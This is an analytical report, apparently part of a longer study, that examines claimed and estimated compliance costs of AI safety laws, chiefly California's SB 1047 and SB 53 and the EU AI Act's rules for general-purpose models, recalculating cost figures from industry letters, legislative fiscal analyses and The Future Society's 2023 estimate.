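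The compute condition excluded still more companies. Andreessen Horowitz listed three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, none from a small company: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. But the bill used that figure for fine-tuning an already covered model. The three totals are for training from scratch, where the threshold was 10^26. The firm's better argument was that the compute used in training runs was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, training runs would grow from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about ten months (ln 3.33 ÷ ln 4.1 ≈ 0.85 years). Leading developers would soon have crossed the compute threshold, and well-funded start-ups some time later. The start-ups would then have been covered only if they also exceeded the dollar threshold, which falling chip prices made easier to stay under.

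The firm also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The June text does not support this. It defined a developer as someone who did the initial training or fine-tuned an existing model with enough compute, and it left responsibility for smaller modifications with the original developer. However, the fine-tuning rule had no dollar minimum at that stage, and the firm was right to object. The August version added a $10 million minimum.

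Andreessen Horowitz also argued that a company cannot know before training whether the bill will cover a model, so it would have to build a shutdown capability into every model. That is hard to believe for most models, since a developer books its compute in advance and knows roughly how many operations it will use. It could be true of a run planned just below the bill's threshold.

### The large developers

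OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the companies most likely to train covered models, all wrote to lawmakers. Their public complaints were mostly about things other than compliance costs.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, after the rewrite, and did not mention compliance cost. It argued that the federal government should handle weapons risks, and that states competing for the same few experts would spread scarce expertise thinner. It also warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. OpenAI wrote that its voluntary safety commitments to the White House "reinforced our existing practices". A company that already does the safety work would face little added cost. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety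 bill will slow innovation* (2024).

Google claimed in a letter that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* quoted the letter and noted that Microsoft had sent one too. Google's phrase could refer to high compliance costs, heavy liability or slow approvals.

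In a five-page letter in June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing the bill called for, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. This can be read as a fairly strong argument about direct cost. Without standard tests to buy or copy, a developer has to invent them, and its compliance budget becomes a research budget with no obvious upper limit. But Meta had signed the Seoul pledges a month earlier, promising to assess these risks and set thresholds for them, so it had already committed to much of that research without the bill.

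Meta's other main objection, as reported in GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations*, was that the bill placed "disproportionate obligations on model developers", who would answer for what others did with their models. The article also included two different explanations of the industry's concerns. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, thought Meta was "trying to avoid spending more time and money on testing". Carlos Gaitan, whose small company Benchmark Labs makes weather forecasts, feared being sued if an arsonist used one of them, though he accepted that the bill did not yet cover his company. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, also thought liability was the companies' real worry, telling The Markup that "liability is alien to tech". Of the three, only Banafa pointed to direct cost, and he offered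 no evidence about Meta's budget.

More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter, circulated by the start-up investor Y Combinator, which claimed that the bill could send developers to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener disputed this because only lying about testing would have been perjury. The August version of the bill removed the possibility of a criminal conviction.

### Anthropic's two letters

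Anthropic's claims deserve more weight than most because the company had done similar work and described the experience. In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it had applied its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to two major product launches and found it "a reasonable burden" for companies able to train a covered model. Anthropic also had an interest in this conclusion, since it presents itself as the safety-minded developer and a law that made its rivals adopt similar frameworks would have cost Anthropic less than it cost them.

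According to the letter, Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, spent "a number of months" drafting and refining the policy, and the first launch still exposed many ambiguities. As an invented example, five senior people each giving a quarter of their time for six months would amount to 0.6 of an FTE-year (5 × 0.25 × 0.5). Even several times that would be a small item in a budget of $100 million. The scarce resource was leaders' attention, and later developers would need less of it because they could copy parts of a published framework.

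Anthropic did object to particular burdens in the July version:

- A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would probably distract the people who were trying to deal with them.
- Training runs can last months, so describing every later test in reproducible detail before a run begins is impractical.
- Whistleblower duties that extended to contractors could reach everyone from data labellers to food vendors, possibly hundreds of thousands of people.

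These are direct costs in staff time, and the cost of the contractor provisions would grow with the number of contractors rather than the number of models. In August, legislators narrowed those provisions, though not as much as Anthropic wanted, and kept the deadline for reporting incidents.

By 21 August, Anthropic (2024) had moved from opposing the bill as written to thinking that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. It told Newsom that the amended version was probably "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", given how much was at stake in preventing catastrophic misuse. Anthropic was weighing the burden against the benefits, so compliance could be feasible in this sense and still be expensive. The claim applies only to large developers.

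Anthropic called the remaining burdens "likely to be manageable", provided the state implemented the bill sensibly. Its main doubt was about the audits. The Government Operations Agency would write the rules for auditors, who would check compliance with every requirement, including the open-ended duty of reasonable care. Depending on how broad those rules were, an audit could be a short checklist or a yearly review that second-guessed a company's research decisions. Any estimate of the audit's cost therefore depends on assumptions about rules that did not exist.

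### What supporters offered in reply

Supporters also mostly described the cost without giving figures. Wiener called the bill "light-touch regulation" and said it simply required large labs to do the testing they had publicly promised. In his press release on the California State Senate website, he referred to "basic precautions" for a handful of very large developers. The bill's backers made the same points on a campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, and added that Wiener was working with developers to make the tests "minimally burdensome".

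The Assembly committee that called the requirements "not onerous" also wrote that the bill "does not create exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models". Besides the overlap with existing practice, it cited the $100 million threshold and the fact that the shutdown duty covers only models a developer controls. These are reasons to expect a low cost, though the threshold only determines which developers would pay.

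If developers were already keeping their promises on testing, the testing duty would have cost them little but also changed little. If they were not, it would have changed more and cost more, so supporters who praised the bill for forcing companies to test properly could not also assume that this testing was free. Supporters could still point to benefits that did not depend on extra testing, such as public safety plans, protection for whistleblowers and an outside check on what companies claimed.

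In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, gave the clearest price for any single duty. He thought most of the required work was worth doing anyway, but that the yearly audit might be a substantial expense. To estimate its price, he set up a question on Manifold, a website where users bet on future events. Bettors gave an 81 percent chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000 if the bill became law. He concluded that audits were very unlikely to cost more than 1 percent of what a model's training compute cost, since a model lasts only a few years.

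The calculation is easy to repeat. With a yearly audit price a, a model life of t years and a compute cost T, the audit share is

a × t ÷ T.

If an annual audit costs $500,000 and training compute costs $100 million, total audit costs equal 0.5 percent of the compute cost after one year, 1 percent after two and 1.5 percent after three. For a model audited for three years, the total stays within the 1 percent limit only if the audit costs less than about $333,000 a year or the compute costs at least $150 million. The share is lower if one audit covers several models, which is the natural reading of the bill.

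The betting odds are weaker evidence than the arithmetic. Mowshowitz described the market as very lightly traded, so a few people set the odds. The question was also whether an audit below $500,000 would be available, and a large developer might well have hired a more expensive firm. Nor does an 81 percent chance of a price below $500,000 determine the average price. If audits cost $400,000 in the likely case and $2 million in the other 19 percent, the expected price is about $700,000 (0.81 × $400,000 + 0.19 × $2 million). Even then, the annual audit would cost about 0.7 percent as much as a $100 million training run. This excludes the developer's staff time preparing for the audit, and all the testing, security and reporting.

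### The claims side by side

| Who made the claim | Sum for a developer's direct cost | Who would pay | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce | none | developers, cloud operators, the state | mainly liability, lost business and lost tax revenue |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | none | open-source developers, small businesses | duties perhaps impossible to meet; less access to AI |
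| R Street Institute | none | AI companies | direct (guidance and fees), liability |
| NetChoice | none | developers near the threshold | direct, uncertainty |
| Engine | none | start-ups that use others' models | fewer open models, less competition |
| Andreessen Horowitz | none | start-ups | direct (lawyers, audits, security), liability |
| OpenAI | none | California's AI industry | slower innovation, departing talent |
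| Meta, in the press quotations | none | open-source developers | liability, missing test standards |
| Anthropic | none | large developers | direct, "likely to be manageable" |
| Wiener, in the press quotations | none | large developers | direct, mostly work already promised |
| thezvi | under $500,000 a year, at 81 percent odds | large developers | direct, audit only |

Opponents who mentioned direct cost were usually talking about start-ups, while Anthropic and the supporters were talking about large developers. Both could have been right, because an amount that a large developer would barely notice can be a serious expense for a company with one model and no legal department.

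### Complaints about the European rules

Critics of SB 1047 pointed to European rules as a warning. Andreessen Horowitz cited Apple and Meta, which had announced they would hold back AI products in the EU because of its regulations. In a letter on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren used Meta's decision to argue that companies might not release models in California.

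Neither example is strong evidence about the cost of the general-purpose duties. Apple's delay concerned the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Meta announced its decision in July 2024, before the AI Act entered into force and a year before the duties for general-purpose models applied. The revenue a company loses by withholding a product is also separate from what it spends on compliance.

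In June 2023, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, more than 150 executives from companies such as Siemens and Renault signed an open letter warning that developers of the most general models would face disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. The executives did not estimate either. The California Chamber raised the same two concerns together a year later.

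When Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, cited legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. The second reason implies extra work, but Kaplan did not say how much. Google signed but objected to slower approvals, departures from EU copyright law and the exposure of trade secrets.

Meta's refusal to sign is also weak evidence that the Code was expensive. Meta avoids the cost of anything the Code requires beyond the Act, but it has to work out and defend its own way of meeting the Act's duties and may face more questions from the AI Office. It could therefore end up spending more on compliance than a signatory.

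## What the official cost figures measure

California's official cost estimates come mostly from the "fiscal effect" part of a committee analysis, in which legislative staff estimate what a bill would cost the state in salaries, contracts and court time. These estimates leave out what companies would spend to comply, and neither side in the SB 1047 debate put a figure on that spending for developers.

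### State money and the suspense file

State spending also determines which bills get a closer financial look. Senator Anna Caballero, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, described the procedure at an August 2024 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). Any bill that would take more than about $100,000 to $150,000 from the General Fund, the state's main account, goes on a "suspense file", and the committee considers those bills together. A bill that cost the state nothing could stay off the file however much it cost companies.

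The Senate committee put SB 1047 on its suspense file on 6 May 2024 and released it with amendments on 16 May, according to LegiScan's bill record, *CA SB1047* (2024). The Assembly's committee released the bill from its own suspense file on 15 August. That day, Gillmore (2024) reported in *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats up AI Debate* that committee staff had put the fiscal impact at "up to $10 million annually". Gillmore added that the total could be higher, depending on how many staff the state needed to oversee the rules and how many cases reached the courts. The figure is a reporter's summary without a breakdown, but both caveats concern costs to the state, namely regulators' salaries and judges' time.

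Each estimate applies to the version of the bill its committee had. *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), from the bill tracker BillSponsor, dates the Senate staff analyses to 3 May and 16 May, so staff started from the 30 April version. The Assembly committee had the 3 July version, and the August amendments were not printed until 19 August. The $10 million estimate was therefore almost certainly for a bill that still contained the Frontier Model Division, which is missing from the version Newsom vetoed.

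Senate staff also listed "increased incarceration costs" among the main items, according to Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, a newsletter post by a critic of the bill. The post took this as a sign that California was preparing to criminalise AI development. A false certificate was then still perjury, a felony, and the state pays for its prisons. The sum is unlikely to have been large, since a handful of developers would each have filed only a few certificates, and the item lost its basis when the perjury clause was removed in August.

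The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous" in June, gave no fiscal figure. Under the fiscal heading, it wrote only that the bill was "keyed fiscal", a label for bills that may cost the state money and so must go to an appropriations committee. Its assurance that start-ups would not face exorbitant costs did not rest on a fiscal estimate.

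People use "the cost of the bill" for both kinds of cost, so readers who know that the bill regulates companies will probably assume that the companies pay the $10 million.

State cost figures are easier to confuse with industry's compliance costs when the state must obey the law itself. StateScoop, a news site about technology in state government, listed figures from the appropriations report on AB 1018, a California bill about automated decisions with serious consequences for people. University of California Health faced more than $40 million in one-time costs and $24 million a year for audits, administration, training and system changes. The State Controller's Office expected to spend more than $1 million a year on new staff. These are compliance costs, because public bodies use the tools that the bill covers. A private hospital chain might face similar costs, but they would not appear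 in the total. SB 1047 had no such overlap between state costs and compliance costs, since no California agency trains models with 10^26 operations.

### Fees as a route from state cost to developer cost

Until August 2024, SB 1047 included a way for the state to pass its costs on to developers. From its introduction in February, the bill allowed the Frontier Model Division to charge fees. These would go into a dedicated fund, which the Division could use only when the Legislature appropriated the money, as LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows for one amended version. By July, the text explicitly limited the fees to the Division's reasonable costs.

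If N developers shared a recoverable state cost B equally, each would pay

F = B ÷ N.

If B is $10 million and there are five developers, F is $2 million a year, or 2 percent of the bill's $100 million threshold. F is $3.3 million with three developers and $1 million with ten.

These results are probably too high. Staff gave $10 million as an upper figure. The fees could cover only the Division's own costs, and part of the $10 million may have been for other work, such as court time. If the Division's costs were a hypothetical $6 million, five developers would have paid $1.2 million each.

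Having few developers to charge could instead have raised the fee. In June, the Assembly committee wrote that the most advanced existing models had used about a tenth of the compute needed for the bill to cover them. The Division might therefore have had nobody to charge at first, and the General Fund would have had to cover its costs. The first one or two companies to cross the threshold could then have faced a large share of those costs.

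As early as May, Hyperdimensional treated the Division's budget as a charge on developers, which was correct for the bill at that stage. It guessed that the Division would start with dozens of staff and that filing a certificate would cost tens of thousands of dollars "if not more". These guesses are hard to reconcile. Suppose the Division had 24 staff costing $250,000 each, including overheads and consultants. It would need $6 million a year, or 120 certificates at $50,000 each. If five developers filed two certificates each, the fee would have to be $600,000. Either the Division would have been much smaller than Hyperdimensional guessed, or the fees would have been much higher.

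The Legislature's digests of the successive versions show that the August amendments ended this route by removing the Division, the fund and the power to charge fees. The state bodies that took over the Division's tasks were not given that power, so the state would have paid for all the work.

The earlier start of the yearly audits offset part of this saving. Assuming the full $2 million fee and the $500,000 audit price from Mowshowitz's betting market, these two items would have cost a developer $2 million a year under the July version in 2026 and 2027, and $500,000 under the final version. From 2028, when the July version also required an audit, its cost would have risen to $2.5 million a year, while the final version's stayed at $500,000. The August changes would therefore have saved each developer $1.5 million a year at first and $2 million a year from 2028. A lower fee would have reduced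 the saving, and with a fee below $500,000 the final version would have been more expensive than the July version until 2028.

### SB 53 and the proposed safety commission

The fiscal analysis of SB 53 is more detailed. In August 2025, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight positions, including attorneys, analysts and IT specialists, to receive incident reports, investigate and enforce the law. The $250,000 per position used above is the $2 million divided by eight, and it slightly overstates salaries and overheads because it includes the consultants.

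The Government Operations Agency estimated another $2.5 million for planning CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. The agency could not break the figure down, and committee staff gave a wider range, from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions. Adding the $2.5 million to the Department's first-year cost gives $3.6 million, more than two thirds of which is for planning a cluster unrelated to regulating developers.

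Staff gave no total for several other items. The Labor Commissioner's costs would depend on the number of whistleblower cases, and the University of California's on whether it ran the cluster. For the courts, staff gave only a rate of about $1,000 per hour of courtroom time.

These sums came from the General Fund or similar state accounts. The analysis listed no fee on developers, and SB 53 gave the state no way to charge them. If five developers had split the Department's $2 million, each would have paid $400,000. The estimate also covered the version of 17 July 2025, which still required yearly outside audits from 2030 and sent incident reports to the Attorney General. By September, the bill had moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, so the Department no longer had that part of the work.

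A proposed ballot initiative would have revived the use of fees to fund oversight, on a larger scale. It would have created a California AI Safety Commission with the power to certify companies' protection plans and, in limited cases, delay an expansion of their models' capabilities. In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, estimated that the initiative would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. Registration fees, penalties and yearly assessments of up to 0.5 percent of a company's California revenue would generally cover this cost.

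If the total were $30 million a year, five companies would pay an average of $6 million each. Each company's share would depend on its revenue. At the top rate, a company with $2 billion of Californian revenue could owe $10 million. Developers would pay this directly, in addition to the cost of their own work on the protection plan.

The Office also considered whether companies would move investment or jobs out of California, which would reduce tax revenue. It called this uncertain and gave no dollar figure. The California Chamber of Commerce had predicted a loss of tens of millions of dollars from SB 1047, a much lighter law than the initiative.

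| Measure priced | Sum | What the money buys | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, version of July 2024 | up to $10 million a year | oversight by the state, with court costs possibly extra | the state, which could recover the Division's part from developers |
| SB 53, version of July 2025 | $1.1 million, then $2 million a year | eight Department of Justice positions and consultants | the state |
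| SB 53, version of July 2025 | $2.5 million in total | planning for CalCompute | the state |
| Commission initiative, January 2026 | tens of millions a year | a new regulator and enforcement | mostly the regulated companies |

### Official estimates of what companies pay

Other official estimates measure companies' costs, but most concern different duties. The best known comes from the impact assessment that the European Commission published with its AI Act proposal in April 2021. The Commission worked out how much staff time each requirement would take and multiplied it by hourly wages. For an average high-risk AI system priced at about €170,000, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, or 5 to 9 percent of the price in total.

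A high-risk system in this sense is a product such as software that ranks job applicants. The 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which the Council and the European Parliament added during the negotiations. The Commission's figures therefore do not include the cost of the duties in Articles 53 and 55, though a later study of general-purpose models reused some of the figures.

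The percentage cannot be applied to frontier training runs either. For a $100 million run, it would give $5 million to $9 million, but this assumes that paperwork grows in proportion to spending on chips. A risk report on a model that cost $1 billion to train does not take ten times as long to write as one on a model that cost $100 million.

The Commission's later figures are estimates of savings. When it proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, it expected to save companies at least €225 million a year by extending the lighter rules for small firms, such as simpler technical documentation, to larger firms with fewer than 750 employees. The wider package of digital law changes that included the Omnibus was expected to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. These estimates cover only the duties that the proposals would change. The Omnibus did not lighten the safety duties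 for models with systemic risk, so the estimates can't be used to work out what those duties cost.

One American estimate did concern frontier developers. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency in the US Commerce Department, proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations or owned very large computing clusters. BIS expected the rule to cover zero to 15 companies and estimated that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The rule was part of President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

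*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, divides the 5,000 hours by 15 companies and gets 333 hours per company. That is about a sixth of an FTE, if a working year has 2,000 hours. Fifteen was the top of the BIS range, so 333 is the lowest average that its figures allow. If there were five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours.

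Three trade groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA, told BIS that its estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also cites a guess by Peko Wan, the head of Pundi X, that each company could face costs of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At about $100 an hour, roughly what a lawyer earns in the official Californian wage data that Rinehart uses, this would be 5,700 to 8,200 hours per company, more than BIS expected from the whole industry. Pundi X helps shops accept cryptocurrency and has no particular knowledge of how frontier developers prepare their reports.

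The BIS estimate covered only reporting. It included the hours a company would spend describing its tests, but not running them. The figure can therefore help to estimate the cost of preparing a statement to the Attorney General or a Model Report, but not the cost of testing or security work.

### The test with language models

Rinehart suspected that agencies underestimate such burdens and tried to use language models to check their figures for the BIS rule and two sets of proposed regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act. One set required businesses to assess the risks of processing personal data, and the other required notices and opt-outs when software makes significant decisions about people. Neither set concerns frontier safety, but the state's economists had published their method for both.

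After speaking to people in the industry, the economists estimated that the risk assessments would take each business 120 hours in the first year. They multiplied this by $56.40, the simple average of the hourly wages of an office worker ($25.91), a compliance officer ($42.67) and a lawyer ($100.61), to get $6,768 per business. This assumes that all three do equal shares of the work. If the lawyer did half and the other two a quarter each, the rate would be $67.45 and the cost $8,094. Rinehart pointed out that many small firms would have to hire consultants, and that at $148 an hour the same 120 hours would cost $17,760.

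Rinehart then asked ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok to act as a compliance officer at an affected company and estimate the hours needed in the first year and in each later year. Their first-year estimates were as follows.

| Rule | Official hours | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessment | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (with Grok) | 400–580 (with Claude) |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
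| BIS reporting | 333 (with 15 companies) | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

Rinehart concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than the official sources. For the first year, only five of the nine answers are clearly higher. Grok's figure for the BIS rule is 14 percent higher, ChatGPT's range for the risk assessment includes the official number, and ChatGPT's other two answers are lower. The answers for later years support Rinehart's conclusion better. California's economists assumed that the yearly work would fall to between 15 and 30 percent of the first year's, or 18 to 36 hours for a risk assessment, while the models' answers ranged from 40 to 240 hours.

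The largest gap in the BIS row also depends on dividing by 15. Claude's figure of 1,140 hours is more than three times the resulting average of 333 hours, but it is only 14 percent above the average of 1,000 hours for five companies. The two figures would match if BIS had expected between four and five respondents.

The bigger problem with the method is that there was nothing to check the models' answers against. Rinehart took the idea from Park and colleagues, who in 2024 used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. They built each simulation from an interview and compared its answers with that person's own. Rinehart's prompts described no real company, and nobody had measured the true number of hours. When the models' estimates differ from the official figure, there is no way to tell which is wrong. The estimates for the BIS rule also differed from one another by a factor of four.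 Asking the models to answer as a compliance officer may have influenced the estimates too, because a compliance officer has reasons to allow plenty of time.

Rinehart presented the estimates cautiously, calling them "heroic" and a "gut check". The suspicion of official figures has some support, though the errors run both ways. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 paperwork estimates. It found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. A convincing test would run the models on rules that have been in force for years, at firms that kept time sheets, and check whether the models' or the agencies' estimates were closer to the recorded hours.

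Rinehart gets totals in the billions of dollars by multiplying a modest cost per firm by as many as 52,326 Californian businesses over ten years. SB 1047 would have covered a handful of companies, so only the cost per firm is relevant here. Even the highest BIS answer, 1,140 hours, comes to about $169,000 at the consultant's rate of $148 an hour, or about $450,000 at $395, the highest rate Rinehart uses. Reporting would have been a minor expense for any company able to train a covered model, even if the true figure was three times the agency's estimate.

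## Independent estimates for the EU rules

The most detailed estimate of what the EU's general-purpose AI rules would cost a developer comes from The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put compliance at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the investment needed to build a model. The study lists its inputs, so anyone can redo the calculation and see which assumptions most affect the result.

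### What the 2023 study priced

The Future Society made its estimate in December 2023, when negotiators had not yet decided whether general-purpose models would face binding rules. It priced Article 28b, the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, because that was the most "heavy-handed" text under negotiation. It therefore expected the result to be an upper bound on the cost of whatever the negotiators agreed.

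Article 28b would have applied to every "foundation model" (the draft's term for a general-purpose model), including open-source ones. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with help from independent experts, and reach appropriate levels of performance, safety and cybersecurity. They would also have had to check their data sources, log energy use, register the model, write technical documentation and run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for making sure the company follows the rules.

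The study covers only part of this list: internal evaluation, external evaluation, and documentation together with quality management. The Future Society left out the rest because it wanted to estimate the incremental cost and thought that developers already did much of the work, such as fine-tuning models to filter out harmful speech. It also noted that energy-efficient hardware saves money. It did not go through the remaining duties one by one.

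The organisation used its estimate to recommend stricter requirements than those then under negotiation, starting at 10^24 FLOP, and a California State Assembly committee analysis later listed it among SB 1047's supporters. This advocacy is a reason to check the choices behind the estimate, but several of them raise the estimated cost. For example, it used San Francisco salaries, which it put at two to three times the European level.

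### Rebuilding the figures

For internal evaluation at 10^24 FLOP, The Future Society assumed five extra full-time staff for three months. Three were operations or legal staff on €200,000 a year. The other two were research scientists on €424,906, the highest salary it found, from an Anthropic job advertisement. The cost is

3 × €200,000 × 3/12 + 2 × €424,906 × 3/12 = €150,000 + €212,453 = €362,453,

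which the study rounds to €362,500. The work then takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute, because more capable models are harder to predict. The same five people need four months at 10^25 FLOP and 5.33 months at 10^26, where the cost is €362,500 × 5.33 ÷ 3 = €644,042.

External evaluation has more parts. The expected cost is

(d × r + s + f) × (1 + p),

where d is the number of days that outside experts work, r is their daily rate, s is the pay of the developer's staff who support them, f is a flat fee for the evaluator's other costs, and p is the chance that the model fails and needs a second evaluation. At 10^26 FLOP the calculation runs as follows:

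1. Experts work ten days a month for three months at $3,000 a day, which comes to $90,000. The study does not give its exchange rate, but €0.92 to the dollar reproduces its results, so this is about €82,800.
2. The developer assigns one operations or legal employee full time and one research scientist half time. Together they cost €412,453 a year, or €103,113 for three months.
3. The flat fee is €30,000, which brings one evaluation to €215,913.
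4. The chance of failing is 90 percent, so the developer expects to pay for 1.9 evaluations, or €410,235.

The published figure is €410,201, and the €34 difference comes from rounding the exchange rate. For smaller models, the evaluation lasts one month and costs about €92,000. The chance of failing is 10 percent at 10^24 FLOP, 50 percent at 10^25 and 75 percent for GPT-4. Most of the increase at 10^26 FLOP comes from the longer evaluation, since a one-month evaluation would cost about €175,000 even with a 90 percent chance of failing.

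The Future Society estimates a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. It took the figures for both from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which put documentation for a high-risk system at €20,000 to €30,000 and a quality management system at roughly €330,000.

| Training compute | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
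| 10^24 FLOP | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | €823,662 |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,333 | €137,948 | €360,000 | €981,281 |
| GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25) | €507,500 | €160,939 | €360,000 | €1,028,439 |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | €1,414,243 |

The total cost rises by only 72 percent while compute rises a hundredfold. Investment grows much faster than the cost, so the cost falls from 1.34 to 0.07 percent of investment.

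The Future Society calculated the shares by dividing each total by the sum of the investment in the model and the compliance cost. At 10^26 FLOP the investment is €1.99 billion, more than 97 percent of which is the purchase price of chips and other hardware. The rest is electricity and one year's pay for half of OpenAI's 2022 staff. The whole hardware price counts towards a single model, even though a developer can reuse the chips for others. The Future Society justifies this by arguing that capital is the constraint on developers and that cloud companies often lacked clusters large enough for such runs. SB 1047's threshold used cloud prices, which give a much smaller sum for the same run, so the same compliance cost would be a larger share of it.

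The study scales its hardware costs up from GPT-4, for which it assumed 25,000 chips at $12,500 each. It gives two values for GPT-4's non-chip hardware, €111.1 million in the appendix and €124.0 million in the main table. The larger value follows from the study's assumption that chips make up 70 percent of hardware spending (€289.3 million ÷ 0.7 × 0.3).

The 1.34 percent at the top of the range is for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, where staff pay is about two thirds of the investment and hardware only about a third. Hardware is a smaller share than for GPT-4 because the study assumes the same €41.4 million of staff pay for both. For models above the final Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the published shares run from 0.42 percent down to 0.07 percent.

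### How well the inputs hold up

The internal evaluation figure covers only salaries, leaving out overheads, company shares and the compute needed to run the tests. Doubling the cost of all the developer's staff, including those who support the outside experts, raises the total at 10^26 FLOP from €1.41 million to €2.25 million.

Team size matters even more. At 10^25 FLOP, the study's five people work for four months, or about 84 working days. That is just enough for the 80 team-days per model that the Code of Practice implies, if they take the four mandatory risks in turn. A developer that used a separate team of five for each risk would need 20 people. If all 20 worked for the full 5.33 months at 10^26 FLOP, the total would be €3.35 million.

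The Future Society oddly assumed that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP had a 90 percent chance of failing its first official evaluation and no chance of failing its second. It argued that a provider that failed twice would be severely problematic and its costs unrepresentative. But if nine out of ten models fail the first time, some will surely fail again. If the chance of failing stayed at 90 percent every time, a model would need 10 evaluations on average (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9)), and external evaluation would cost €2.16 million.

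A bigger problem is that the study's estimate includes the cost of the second test but not the cost of fixing the model between the two tests. Developers might have to retrain the model or build new filters, which could easily cost more than both evaluations.

Repeat evaluations matter less under the final rules, because the Code leaves the provider to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, and outside evaluators supply evidence instead of a pass mark. One expert working 20 days on each of the four risks would cost $240,000, or about €220,800. Adding the study's figures for support staff and the flat fee brings one round to about €354,000, or about €575,000 with two experts per risk. The published €410,201 falls between these estimates, so it is a reasonable figure for the Code, though the reasoning behind it no longer applies.

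The €30,000 flat fee is based on the cost of certifying products in other industries, which ranged from €4,500 for low-voltage electrical equipment to €55,000 for construction products. The five examples in the study average €25,600. Certifying a car part against a settled standard is very different from testing a language model for dangerous abilities, but the flat fee is too small for this to matter much. Raising it to €100,000, the highest price that practitioners usually quoted, adds only €133,000 to the total.

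The €330,000 for quality management matters more, because it makes up 23 percent of the total at 10^26 FLOP and 40 percent at 10^24. It is almost twice the €170,000 price of the Commission's average high-risk system, so it makes sense only as a company-wide cost shared by many products, but the study counts it in full for every model. A developer releasing three models at 10^26 FLOP in one year would therefore pay €4.24 million, compared with €3.58 million if it paid to set up the system only once. The study also leaves out yearly upkeep, which lowers its estimate.

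The Commission's method is also open to dispute. In *The AI Act*, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022) reviewed it for the consultancy Intellera and recalculated the cost for small firms with high-risk systems. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, they got about €4 million when compliance cost was a fixed proportion of the product's market value, and €301,200 with their own approach, which fell to €229,444 with support from EU-backed innovation hubs and testing facilities. The choice of method alone changed the estimate by a factor of about 13. The Future Society avoided this problem by borrowing fixed sums instead of percentages.

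The next table changes one assumption at a time at 10^26 FLOP, and then all of them together.

| Assumption | Total per model |
|---|---|
| As published | €1.41 million |
| Flat fee of €100,000 | €1.55 million |
| Outside experts at $6,000 a day | €1.57 million |
| Quality management system at twice the price | €1.74 million |
| Developer's staff at twice the cost | €2.25 million |
| Ten external evaluations | €3.16 million |
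| Internal team of 20 | €3.35 million |
| All of these | €10.6 million |

Using more pessimistic values for every input can thus multiply the estimate by about seven and a half. An estimate much above €10 million per model would have to include a cost that the study leaves out.

### What the estimate leaves out

Negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023 (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024, *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*), so the text the study priced was out of date almost immediately. The final rules kept some of Article 28b's duties, dropped others and added new ones.

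| Work | Draft Article 28b | In the 2023 estimate? | Final Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | yes | yes, salaries only | yes, with four mandatory risks |
| Outside evaluators | yes | yes | yes, with exceptions |
| Technical documentation | yes | yes | yes |
| Quality management system | yes | yes | no direct equivalent; a Framework and assigned responsibilities instead |
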